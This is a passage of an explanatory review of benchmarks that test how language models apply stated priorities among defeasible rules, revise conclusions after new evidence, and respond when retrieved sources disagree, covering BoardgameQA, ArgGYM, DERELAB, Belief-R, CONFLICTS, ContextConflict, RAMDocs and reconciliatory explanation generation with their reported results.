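The language models of 2023 did badly. Kazemi and colleagues tested some models that they had trained on the problems and others that were given only a few worked examples in the prompt. The trained models did reasonably well at depth 1 but much worse at depths 2 and 3. The others, including PaLM 540B, then one of Google's largest models, did poorly at every depth. Guessing would have scored about 33%, since the three labels were equally common.

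To test whether the conflicts were responsible, Kazemi and colleagues generated versions with a 0, 20, 50 or 80% chance of a conflict at each step. Every model they tried did worse as conflicts became more common. BERT, a small early model, beat guessing at 0 and 20% but fell to about the level of guessing at 50 and 80%. Models also did slightly better on a version with mostly Type 1 conflicts than on one with mostly Type 2, as one would expect if checking the opposing rule takes extra work.

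When Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 correctly labelled answers from each model by hand, they often found faulty proofs. In one problem, a badger lands on a certain square if a cougar makes a deal with it and a pelican shouts at it. PaLM 540B established the deal but not the shouting, described a conflict with another rule that did not exist, and still arrived at the right label. Label accuracy therefore overstated how well the models handled priorities.

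The typical errors have changed. In 2023, Kazemi and colleagues tested a version of PaLM they had adapted to the task on problems whose correct answer was "unknown", with roughly 330 at each depth. It got 268 right at depth 1 but only two at depth 2, where it had more rules to search and nearly always produced a proof, even when none existed. By early 2025, when Kazemi and others included a BoardgameQA task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, models were instead answering "unknown" too often. The test's uneven treatment of missing information may have contributed, because a cautious model could answer "unknown" whenever a higher-ranked rule might apply.

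In 2026, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, reported that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model in thinking mode, answered 92.8% of BoardgameQA problems correctly. It has less than a hundredth as many parameters as PaLM 540B. The improvement is large, but its size depends on which versions of the test one compares. The 92.8% is an average over 15 subsets with 1,000 problems each. One subset contains no conflicts at all, and three contain no "unknown" problems, so that guessing would earn 50% on them. The scores on individual subsets, and on the task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, vary:

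| Version of BoardgameQA | Qwen3.5-4B, % correct |
|---|---|
| All 15 subsets | 92.8 |
| Three labels, depth 1 | 96.0 |
| Three labels, depth 2 | 93.5 |
| Three labels, depth 3 | 88.9 |
| No conflicts | 96.9 |
| Many conflicts | 91.5 |
| Task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* | 85.5 |

Qwen3.5-4B's 85.5% is the figure to compare with the scores of early 2025 models, since those models were tested on the *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* version. The rows for depths 1 to 3 are the closest match for the 2023 results. By either measure, a small model can now apply stated priorities correctly most of the time. Conflicts still make the problems harder, but Qwen3.5-4B's score drops by about 5 points between problems with no conflicts and problems with many, whereas BERT's dropped to the level of guessing.

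Not every recent model does as well. On a sample of 1,500 problems, Deveci and colleagues found scores from 73.2% for the small Gemma 4 E4B to 96.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Size does not reliably predict the score, since the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 73.9%, well below the much smaller Qwen. Eight of the twelve models and settings reached at least 90%, so BoardgameQA does little to distinguish among the stronger models.

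### A harder test with arguments and counterarguments

The problems in ArgGYM, a test that Deveci and colleagues built, require more than a single conclusion. They contain arguments, which are chains of rules that start from premises, and one argument can attack another's premise, its conclusion, or its use of a rule. In the penguin example, an argument that Tweety is not a penguin would attack the premise. An argument that uses Rule 3 attacks the conclusion "Tweety flies" by supporting its opposite. An argument that Tweety is a cartoon character would attack the use of the rule "birds fly", because that rule gives no reason to expect a cartoon bird either to fly or not to fly.

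Priorities determine which of these attacks succeed, though a counterattack may then defeat a successful one. Once all attacks are resolved, a claim is justified if an argument for it survives, overruled if every argument for it is defeated, and undecided otherwise. A claim can remain undecided when two arguments attack each other and neither has priority. BoardgameQA excludes this situation.

The test has 12 tasks and 1,440 items. In half of the tasks, the model analyses an existing problem, for example by giving the status of several claims or finding every point where the support for a claim fails. In the other half, it changes the problem to produce a requested result, such as overruling a claim that was justified. Most items are written in symbols instead of English sentences, and a program computes the correct answers. When Deveci and colleagues recomputed the status of every claim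 with separately written software, all the results agreed, so errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain low scores.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, did best, completing 82.4% of the items at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro came next with 62.9%, then DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 45.0%. Qwen3.5-4B, which did so well on BoardgameQA, completed only 22.4%. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so the strongest models available at the end of 2026 may do better.

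Many failed answers were mostly right. On the task about the status of claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned 89.7 points out of 100 when each claim counted separately, but got every claim in an item right only 34.2% of the time. Part of such a gap is expected, because a model that is right about 90% of claims, with errors scattered at random, would get all six claims in an item right only about 53% of the time. But in nearly every comparison that Deveci and colleagues made, models got every claim in an item right more often than random scattering would predict, so the mistakes must have clustered in particular items. Models did worse on claims that depended on long chains of rules and, in most cases, on claims whose correct status was undecided.

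Partial credit can therefore overstate a model's performance. If a model misjudges one attack early in a chain, it may describe most of the problem correctly and still reach the wrong result on the claim that matters to the user.

### When the model has to supply the priorities

In one ArgGYM task, which reverses the usual problem, the model receives the facts and rules and has to add priorities that give certain claims a requested status. In the penguin example, the model would receive the three rules unranked and have to rank them so that "Tweety flies" is overruled.

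The difficulty depends on which principle is used to compare arguments. Under the last-link principle, only the final default rule in each argument normally counts. The argument that Tweety flies ends with Rule 2 and the opposing argument ends with Rule 3, so ranking Rule 3 above Rule 2 is enough to decide between them. Under the weakest-link principle, premises and earlier rules also count, because an argument is only as strong as its weakest part.

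Strong models solved all or nearly all of the last-link items on this task. No model at any setting solved more than 26.7% of the weakest-link items, which always required ranking premises as well as rules. In 31 of the 42 combinations of model and setting, the model solved at most 2 of these 60 items. Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar trouble on other tasks. Asked to find where the support for a claim failed, it was right on every last-link item but on only 15% of the weakest-link items.

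Weakest-link problems were not always harder for models. When diagnosing why a claim failed, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.3% on them and 28.3% on last-link problems. Deveci and colleagues also generated the two sets of problems separately, so the sets may differ in other ways. To control for this, they gave Qwen3.5-4B the same 120 problems about the status of claims under both principles. It did better with last-link on the half originally written for weakest-link, but the difference on the other half was too small to be conclusive.

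The wording of the prompts may also be a cause. The published samples name the principle without defining it, so a model that takes "weakest-link" to mean something slightly different could reason carefully and still fail. Whatever the cause, the results show that a model can succeed with one way of ranking arguments and fail with another.

### What training improved

The program that checks ArgGYM answers can also train models. Deveci and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B attempt newly generated problems many times and rewarded it mainly for complete, correct answers. On items it had never seen, its success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It also improved by about 30 percentage points on combinations of task and difficulty absent from training, so the gains extended beyond the kinds of problems it had practiced.

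Training raised success from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that required changing a problem to produce a result, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that required analysing an existing problem. A model can apparently learn to find changes that work without becoming nearly as good at assessing a set of arguments. Training did not improve results on the weakest-link items that required new priorities. The model answered these correctly in just 1 of 2,480 attempts during training, so a method that rewards success could teach it little about them.

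Little of the improvement carried over to other tests. The trained model gained 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 on LogicNMR, which also states its rules and exceptions explicitly, though the model had little room to improve on LogicNMR. It gained 2.0 points on δ-NLI, which tests whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an inference, partly because its answers were more readable. Its score on LogicBench's yes-or-no questions about reasoning with priorities fell from 75.0% to 68.8%, but there were only 80 of these questions. Practice with priorities in symbolic form did not give this model a general skill of handling them, but the experiment covered only one small model and one training run, so larger models might generalise better.

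### When contrary evidence arrives later

BoardgameQA presents all the facts, rules and priorities at once. In a conversation, information arrives piece by piece, and a model may already have committed to an answer when new information overturns it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) studies this situation with a program that generates conversations and computes the correct answer after each new piece of information.

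A conversation like the penguin example would begin with the rule that birds fly and the fact that Tweety is a bird. The model would answer whether Tweety flies, be told that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, and answer again. Sadhu and colleagues replace the real words with invented ones, such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so that a model cannot answer using facts about penguins from its training. In some conversations, the sources differ in reliability, and a claim from a higher-ranked source overrides one from a lower-ranked source. Others include irrelevant updates, which should not change the answer.

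In many of the conversations, the model answers two questions after each update. One is whether the original conclusion holds (yes, no or unknown), and the other is whether the update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. The full test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions.

Sadhu and colleagues use these answers to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with an existing belief and resist evidence that does not. They take the turns at which the model has just answered yes and compare its accuracy after supporting updates with its accuracy after defeating ones:

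bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after defeating updates

They also calculate an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer after a supporting update by the odds after a defeating one. If a model is right after 90 of 100 supporting updates and 60 of 100 defeating updates, the bias gap is 30 percentage points and the odds ratio is (90/10) ÷ (60/40), or 6. A model without the bias would have a gap of 0 and an odds ratio of 1.

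Nearly all of the nine models showed the bias in problems with default rules. A large gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating updates may come from a model repeating its earlier answer, which is a simpler explanation than the one the bias's name suggests, that the model weighs evidence differently depending on whether it agrees with its belief. A model that ignored every update and repeated itself would be right after each supporting update, when the correct answer is still yes, and wrong after each defeating one. The belief in question is also an answer from earlier in the conversation, not something learned in training as in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

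When asked how each update affected the conclusion, several models correctly answered that an update weakened it, but they kept the conclusion anyway. They had evidently not ignored the update, and Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the failure lies in revising the belief rather than in understanding the evidence.

In everyday language, evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. Dark clouds make a dry day less likely, but someone may still reasonably expect one. A model that answers "weakened" and then "yes" could be treating the conclusion as less likely but still probable, while the test's rules require a "no" once a default is defeated. If the prompt makes those rules clear, the model is still wrong, but its error may partly be about how much a single exception counts.

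The models in this study were mostly small or no longer new. GPT-5.1, which ran without extended reasoning, correctly answered 64.3% of the easier questions about default conclusions and 55.1% of the harder ones, but more than 90% of the easier problems about inherited properties. These figures are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models would fail to revise.

Belief-R, a test that Wilie and others published in 2024, produces a more extreme result. The model first draws a conclusion and then receives new information, which should change the conclusion in some items but not in others. The score averages the model's accuracy on the two kinds of item, so a model that always or never revised its conclusion would score 50.

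Deveci and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and setting on Belief-R, and all scored between 48.2 and 50.6. Almost all the models simply kept their conclusions. In a separate run on the full test, Qwen3.5-4B was right on 97.3% of the items where it should keep its conclusion and 2.4% of those where it should revise it. Training on ArgGYM did not change this. The comparison did not include any of the proprietary models either.

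The same small model answers more than 90% of BoardgameQA problems correctly but almost never revises its conclusions on Belief-R. The tests differ in several ways, so no single difference can explain the contrast. Still, the results suggest that following a stated ranking is a different skill from recognising, without one, that new information should overturn a conclusion.

### What a priority rule leaves out

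A model that receives a ranking can apply it without working out why the statements conflict. "Penguins do not fly" ranks above "birds fly" because the more specific rule describes an exception to the general one, but a model can solve the problem without knowing this. In BoardgameQA, the ranking often has no such reason behind it, because a coin flip decided which of the frog's rules ranked higher. Even the ArgGYM task in which models create their own priorities accepts any permitted ranking that produces the requested result, whether or not anyone could justify it. DeFAb, another recent test built on defeasible rules, comes closer to requiring an explanation because it is about abduction.

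When someone with the authority to decide has already said which statement takes priority, it is an advantage that a model can follow that rule without working out why the statements conflict. If a company tells its chatbot that the current returns policy replaces all earlier versions, the chatbot should apply the current policy without investigating why it changed.

When both statements are true, the same approach can make a model lose true information, even if it follows the rule perfectly. A rule that the newest article wins would keep one year from the articles about Toyota and discard the others. A rule that ranked "Cassie hates coffee" above the report of her daily purchases would lead a model to deny the purchases.

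A ranking can also produce the right answer without explaining the conflict. If the page with the correct *Prison Break* date ranks higher, the model will give that date without identifying why the other page has the wrong one. Knowing the reason would help a user decide whether to trust that page about anything else.

Someone also has to create the ranking. A chatbot that searches the web usually receives pages that nobody has ranked for the user's question, and a sensible ranking depends on why the pages disagree. For example, recency should matter a lot if one page is out of date, but not at all if the pages describe different events.

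## Answering when retrieved sources disagree

When a chatbot searches the web and finds pages that disagree, it has to decide from the pages themselves how to respond. Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the pages disagree, and they specify a response for each reason.

### Five reasons and five responses

CONFLICTS, the benchmark that Cattan and colleagues built to test this, pairs each of its 458 queries with about nine results from a real Google search. Two annotators with training in linguistics read the relevant passages, independently chose one of five labels and settled their differences by discussion. A third annotator then reviewed the result. Each label has its own expected response:

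| Label (number of queries) | Example | What the sources state | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict (161) | When did the Titanic set sail? | "Wednesday 10th April 1912"; "April 1912" | Answer plainly |
| Complementary information (115) | Who has the biggest airport? | King Fahd in Saudi Arabia, by area; Atlanta, by passengers | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes (115) | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Small studies found benefits; another page advises against it | Report the dispute neutrally |
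| Outdated information (62) | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | 258 as of May 2022; 279 as of March 2024 | Prefer the newest |
| Misinformation (5) | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | April 4, 2017; May 30, 2017 | Ignore the false source |

Combining the answers about airports reconciles them using an explanation already in the text. The space station query requires some reconciliation and some arbitration. Cattan and colleagues accept a response that gives 279 as the latest count and adds that 258 people had visited by May 2022, which answers the question and explains the older page's figure. They reject a response that presents 258 and "over 260" as if two sources disagreed.

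Some of the labels are debatable. "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" is labeled complementary information because the answer depends on the city. Whether fasting helps people with diabetes may also depend on the patient, yet that query is labeled a dispute. Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are often subtle, and an answer that reconciles the pages about fasting may be reasonable even though the label makes it an error.

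The numbers in the table reflect how Cattan and colleagues chose the queries, not how common each kind of disagreement is on the web. The benchmark also has only five cases of misinformation, too few to show much about how models treat false pages. Cattan and colleagues think search engines had already ranked most such pages below the top ten.

### How often models respond as expected

One response to the *Prison Break* query said that the season premiered on April 4 and "was released on May 30". It contains the right date, and a source supports each sentence, but Cattan and colleagues count it as a failure because it accommodates a page that was wrong. They therefore score three things separately: whether the response includes the correct answer, whether the sources support its sentences, and whether it handles the disagreement in the expected way. An LLM judges the third, and it agreed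 with human judgments on 89% of a sample of 100 responses.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, included the correct answer 90.8% of the time in thinking mode but behaved as expected only 68.3% of the time. The results by category show where it went wrong. In the middle column, the model first had to predict the label, and in the last column, Cattan and colleagues gave it the correct label.

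| Category | No help, % as expected | Own prediction, % | Told the label, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Without help, Gemini did best at combining compatible answers. The pages about airports mention area and passenger numbers, so a model can show the answers are compatible by repeating each with its qualification. That is much easier than thinking of Cassie's coworkers. The 83.3% is therefore good evidence that models can combine answers when the text shows how they fit together, but weak evidence about whether models can come up with the explanation themselves. When Gemini failed on these queries, it usually gave only one of the correct answers.

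Disputes were by far the hardest category. When Gemini failed, it either presented one side or gave several views while strongly favouring one. It wrote a neutral summary 36.2% of the time without a category, 73.3% when it first predicted the query's category from a list, and 87.9% when it was told that the query was a dispute. The list added no information about the query itself, so most of these failures seem to come from the model's default behaviour rather than an inability to write neutrally.

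Knowing the label helped less with outdated and false pages, probably because the model still had to work out which page was wrong. On queries without a conflict, predicting the label first made answers slightly worse. Models typically failed on these queries by hedging, either expressing uncertainty or mentioning several possible answers to a question that has only one.

The 36.2% may be much too low. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 on 406 of the queries, using the same model with thinking off. They found the expected behaviour on 82.4% of disputes without help and on 97.1% with the correct label. Their LLM judge was more lenient, and it's hard to say which judge was more accurate. Theirs agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92 of 100 answers, but about 90% of the answers were acceptable,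 so a judge that approved everything would have agreed nearly as often.

Gemini 2.5 Flash thus mishandled between a sixth and two thirds of the disputes, depending on the judge and the setup. There is stronger evidence that giving the model the correct label helps. In the new experiment, this raised the rate of expected behaviour across all categories from 87.9% to 95.3% according to one judge, and from 91.1% to 96.8% according to a second. When the model predicted the labels itself, one judge found a small improvement and the other found none.

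### Working out why the sources disagree

Predicted labels can only help if they are usually right. The best model that Cattan and colleagues tested chose the correct label for 65.3% of queries, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.0%.

That was at its lowest thinking setting. At the default setting, which allows more thinking, its score fell to 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did slightly worse with thinking on than off, though that difference could be chance. Khatri and colleagues don't explain the result. More reasoning might help a model follow a long chain of rules but not judge where one category ends and another begins, which the annotators had to discuss before they could agree.

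Khatri and colleagues focused mainly on decision models, which choose among fixed options and return a probability for each without writing any text. These models are fast and cheap enough to run before every search-based answer. Eleven of them scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. When the quarter of queries on which each model was least confident went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight of the eleven combinations did about as well as Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost.

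An attempt to simplify the task went badly. Instead of asking for one of five labels, Khatri and colleagues asked a set of yes-or-no questions, including whether the results gave different answers and whether all of those answers could be correct. They then combined the probabilities:

P(complementary) = P(answers differ) × P(all could be correct)

The scheme divided the remaining probability of a disagreement among disputes, outdated pages and misinformation. Under this scheme, a decision model called Jev 1.13 labelled 89 of 102 disputes as complementary information, and its overall accuracy fell from 61.8% to 47.3%. All eleven models did worse with this scheme than with the direct question.

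In an earlier trial on a few queries, Jev gave an average probability of 0.69 that all the answers to a disputed question could be correct, close to the 0.81 it gave for complementary ones. Suppose it also gives a probability of 0.9 that the answers differ. The formula then assigns 0.9 × 0.69, or 0.62, to complementary information and leaves 0.28 for the other three kinds of disagreement combined. Jev distinguished the two categories fairly well when asked directly whether the topic was contested, and asking that question first restored its accuracy to 63.5%. But the new order didn't significantly improve on the direct question for any model, and it was significantly worse for four.

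The question "Could all of these be correct?" is close to Cattan and colleagues' test of whether one person could agree with every answer. A model that answers yes too easily will present a real dispute as a set of compatible facts. Because Jev writes no reasoning, this failure is only a possible risk for an LLM given the same question.

Khatri and colleagues also removed every publication date, which made no significant difference to accuracy even though one of the categories is outdated information. They suggest that the models recognise old pages from phrases such as "as of" and "former". To get more cases of misinformation, they rewrote one page for each of 96 queries on which the sources had agreed, so that it gave a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52.1% of the altered sets and found no conflict in 28.1%.

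A single label for a query also leaves out which of the answers conflict. One of the CONFLICTS queries is about where the hot dog originated. Frankfurt and Vienna both claim the sausage that preceded it, while the Chicago-style hot dog came later and is compatible with either claim. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) describes a score that takes this into account. An LLM splits a response into separate answers and lists the pairs that the response presents as conflicting. Recall is the share of real conflicts that appear in the list, and precision is the share of listed conflicts that are real. A response that presented Frankfurt, Vienna and Chicago as three rival birthplaces would get full marks on a test that only checked whether it mentioned a disagreement. Under this score, its recall would be 100% but its precision would be 33%, because only one of the three listed conflicts is real.

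### Six types of conflict, two kinds of task

Yang and colleagues divide conflicts differently in ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 items. Three of their six types have a single correct answer, and the score is the share of questions a model gets right:

- Inferential conflicts, where lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions. Some items contain two diagnoses of one patient, one of which rests on a faulty step.
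- Misinformation, where some of the texts are false. One item asks whether activating a certain enzyme, for instance with the drug metformin, reduces established lung fibrosis in mice.
- Temporal conflicts, where each text is true at its own time. One item asks which university a researcher attended in 2030, and gives texts about two universities at different dates.

For the other three types, the model should write a summary that uses all the texts fairly:

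- Ambiguity, where the texts describe different people or things with the same name, such as the musician Peter Cusack and the rugby league player Peter Cusack.
- Granularity, where the texts differ in their level of detail.
- Perspective, where the texts take different positions, for example on whether to extend the school day.

Yang and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 scored highest on temporal conflicts (68.0%) and misinformation (61.5%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on inferential conflicts, with only 44.3%. They conclude that multi-step reasoning is a bottleneck when the evidence conflicts.

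One of their published examples suggests that the wording of the items may also lower the scores. It asks whether Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor who wrote a book about Gregorian chant, loved music. One statement is that people who write instructional books about music are often enthusiastic about it, and the other is that a scholar may study chant for historical or religious reasons. The expected answer is "uncertain", but the instructions allow that answer only if the evidence leads to conflicting conclusions. A careful reader could say that the statements are compatible and merely fail to settle the question, in which case the instructions would rule out the expected answer.

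The misinformation items are hard for a different reason. One, about lung fibrosis, pairs a true research finding with two false ones that GPT-5 wrote in the same scientific style. Nothing in the texts identifies the false findings, and they outnumber the true one, so a model needs medical knowledge from its training to answer well. A model that stays close to its sources can still answer badly when those sources are false. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 38.6% on misinformation, although the supplied texts supported 89.9% of the claims in its responses.

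### Measuring whether a summary uses every source

There is no single correct summary to compare against, so Yang and colleagues measure how evenly a summary draws on its source texts. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to calculate how much each text helps a small language model predict the summary's wording.

Take a summary based on two texts. The small model reads the summary with neither text, with each one alone, and with both, and each time it receives a score for how well it predicts the words. (The score is the average log-probability per token, so a number closer to zero means a better prediction.) Suppose the results are:

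| Texts supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 |
| Text 1 only | −1.7 |
| Text 2 only | −2.6 |
| Both | −1.5 |

Text 1 improves the score by 1.3 when added first and by 1.1 when added after Text 2, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.2. Text 2 improves the score by 0.4 when added first and by 0.2 when added after Text 1, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Text 1 contributes 80% of the total improvement and Text 2 20%.

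The balance score turns these shares into one number. With *n* texts whose shares, from smallest to largest, are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is

balance = [1 / (*n* − 1)] × Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *p*ᵢ

For two texts, this is the larger share minus the smaller one, or 0.6 in the example. Despite the score's name, lower is better. A score of 0 means the summary uses all texts equally, and 1 means it uses only one.

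The best models scored about 0.20 on ambiguity and granularity and 0.30 on perspective. Two human annotators rated how much each text had contributed, and their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic score agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a usable but imprecise substitute for a human rater.

A summary that uses every text equally can also be unfair to the views in them. If four texts favour a longer school day and one opposes it, a summary that uses all five equally gives 80% of its space to one side. Giving the opposing text more space may help a reader who wants to understand the dispute.

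### The advantage of coming first

The Shapley values also showed that models rely too heavily on whichever text comes first. In summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the first text contributed 69.0% on ambiguity, 38.4% on granularity and 35.0% on perspective. Equal shares, based on the average number of texts per item, would have been about 34%, 19% and 22%. All seven models favoured earlier texts to some degree.

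Yang and colleagues then shuffled the texts and measured again, in case the first text had been the most useful one. Whichever text now came first still contributed the most, at 59.0%, 35.3% and 47.4% on the same three types. Position itself evidently gives a text an advantage. A search engine's ranking can therefore act as an unstated priority rule, making a summary of a dispute lean towards the highest-ranked page.

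The order of search results affects the diagnosis of a conflict less than it affects the summary. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its label for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they repeated the request unchanged. Its accuracy stayed about the same. The decision models varied widely, and one changed its label for 42.1% of queries.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. They first trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B whether a prompt contained a conflict. It did well on most types of conflict in the middle and later layers, which suggests that the model represents many conflicts it then fails to handle. However, they usually made the conflict-free prompts by removing texts, so the classifier might partly have detected the number of texts. That can't fully explain the results,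 since the classifier stayed near chance on news articles that differed only in emphasis and framing.

They then compared the activations for a prompt containing all the texts with those for prompts containing one text each. If the model used the texts equally, the combined activations should be near the average of the single-text ones, but in every layer they were shifted towards those for the first text.

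This suggested a remedy called activation steering, in which an engineer adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it writes:

1. Collect the activations for each text alone and for all the texts together, on a fifth of the items.
2. For each layer, calculate the average difference between the combined activations and the midpoint of the single-text ones.
3. On the remaining items, push the activations a fixed distance towards the midpoint at every token the model writes.

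The procedure needs no further training and no correct answers. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts, from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones and from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation. Its balance scores, where lower is better, also improved, for example from 0.42 to 0.31 on ambiguity.

The larger GPT-OSS-20B gained 10 points on inferential conflicts but less than 1 point on temporal ones, where it was already much better than Llama. Its balance on granularity got slightly worse. Steering may therefore help weak models most. It also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of most commercial chatbots don't have. Yang and colleagues have not yet tried it on models larger than 20 billion parameters.

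### Several conflicts in one prompt

CONFLICTS gives each query one label, but a single search can return both compatible answers and false ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset built for this situation. One of its questions is what year Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third gives 1998 for the basketball player, because the experimenters replaced the correct year, and a fourth doesn't help answer the question.

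When sources give Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963, 1956 and 1998, a good response explains that 1963 and 1956 belong to two different people with that name, and rejects 1998. A model that always picks one answer would leave out one of the two people, while a model that always tries to reconcile its sources might invent a third Michael Jordan born in 1998.

RAMDocs has 500 queries, with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and none of the false ones. When Wang and colleagues put all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 32.6% of queries, GPT-4o mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B on 20.6%. The same Llama model scored 54.2% on AmbigDocs, a simpler test that contains namesakes but no planted errors. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

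Wang and colleagues also proposed MADAM-RAG, a method that first gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation. The agents then see the joint answer and may revise their own, for up to three rounds or until no agent changes its answer. In the Jordan example, the agents for 1963 and 1956 can both keep their answers once it is clear that their documents describe different men, while the agent for 1998 has to justify a date that contradicts another document about the same man.

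The method brought large gains on a test that contained only misinformation, where Llama's score rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. The gains on RAMDocs were small, from 32.6% to 34.4% for Llama and from 20.6% to 26.4% for Qwen. With five or six documents and three rounds, answering one question can also take about twenty calls to the model instead of one.

Wang and colleagues also took questions with two correct answers and varied how many documents supported each. As the support for one answer grew from one document to three, the ordinary prompt's score fell by up to 8%, because the model increasingly left out the other answer. MADAM-RAG was less sensitive to the imbalance, since one agent always answers from the lone document. False documents did far more damage, and raising their number from one to three lowered the ordinary prompt's score by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained higher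 than the ordinary prompt's.

Counting documents is a poor guide in both situations. A model that relies on the count could leave out the professor's correct birth year if few pages mention him, or accept 1998, which is wrong, if many pages repeat it.

### When the model has no pages to compare

All of these tests supply the conflicting texts, as does ConfRAG (Yuan and others, 2026), a benchmark on reasoning over conflicting web pages. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups ConfRAG with tests of whether models can detect or reconcile disagreements in supplied evidence. The paper's own test requires models to answer from memory. Pan and colleagues searched a collection of little-read web pages for disagreements about the same fact, kept those where they could find independent support for both versions, and wrote 1,094 questions about them.

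One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which some pages give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. Of 32 models, Kimi K3 did best, giving both versions on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%. On 2.4%, it gave no correct version or added a wrong one. The usual problem was therefore leaving out a version, as it was when Gemini answered queries with several correct answers in CONFLICTS. A user who sees only one date can't tell from the answer that another exists.

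Reasoning helped more here than with labelling conflicts. Turning it on raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B, but made almost no difference to the smallest Qwen3.5 models. In some cases, a model concluded while reasoning that one version was the consensus and left out the other. Models were also more likely to give both versions when more pages in the collection supported the rarer one. This is only a correlation, because Pan and colleagues can't tell whether the models had trained on those pages.

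Giving both versions does not always improve an answer. One of the released questions asks where Barack Obama was born and accepts both Honolulu and Mombasa, so a model that gives only Honolulu, the true answer, is counted as incomplete. In such cases, a model scores higher if it includes the false answer too.

Other questions have two answers that are easy to reconcile. For example, the accepted answers for how many people died in the Columbine High School shooting are 13 and 15. The higher number includes the two attackers, but a model gets full credit for giving both numbers even if it doesn't explain the difference.

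## Asking a model to explain how both statements can be true

Chan and colleagues score explanations of how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true, which the Columbine question did not require. In reconciliatory explanation generation (REG), a model receives two such statements, both short, and writes one sentence that would reconcile them, with no documents to search.

In the October 2026 revision of the study, Chan and colleagues test 13 models. A single LLM judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, does the main scoring. An earlier version used 18 models and nine judges, so the two versions' figures are not comparable.

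### Two conditions

REG uses the terms of NLI. One statement is the premise, *p*, the other is the hypothesis, *h*, and the sentence the model writes is the explanation, *e*. The judge, *J*, reads two texts at a time and answers "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". A pair enters the test only if the judge calls it a contradiction at the start, which in symbols is *J*(*p*, *h*) = contradiction. The explanation then has to meet two conditions:

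- **Effectiveness:** *J*(*p* + *e*, *h*) = entailment. Someone who reads the premise followed by the explanation would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.
- **Coherence:** *J*(*p*, *e*) ≠ contradiction and *J*(*e*, *p*) ≠ contradiction. The explanation does not contradict the premise.

An explanation succeeds if it meets both criteria. The judge checks coherence with the two texts in both orders because a language model may answer differently when their order changes, even though this should, by definition, make no difference.

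In one pair, the premise describes a group of people who shared a cave, where "a single large clay pot cooked all of their food". The hypothesis is that they cooked with several clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, explained that the group replaced the pot several times as it wore out, so they used several pots over time. The judge checked this as follows:

1. It read the premise and the explanation together and compared them with the hypothesis. People who keep replacing a worn-out pot use several pots, so the answer was entailment.
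2. It compared the premise with the explanation, in both orders. A group can do all its cooking in one pot and still replace that pot when it wears out, so the judge found no contradiction.

The explanation adds the fact that the pot wore out. It also depends on reading "a single pot" as one pot at a time, because no individual pot cooked all the food.

Suppose the model had repeated the hypothesis, "They cooked with several clay pots," as its explanation. The premise plus this sentence entails the hypothesis. But the test includes only pairs that the judge has already labeled contradictory, so if *e* = *h*, then *J*(*p*, *e*) = *J*(*p*, *h*) = contradiction, and the explanation fails on coherence. Repeating the premise fails on effectiveness instead, because it adds no information that would change the judge's first label.

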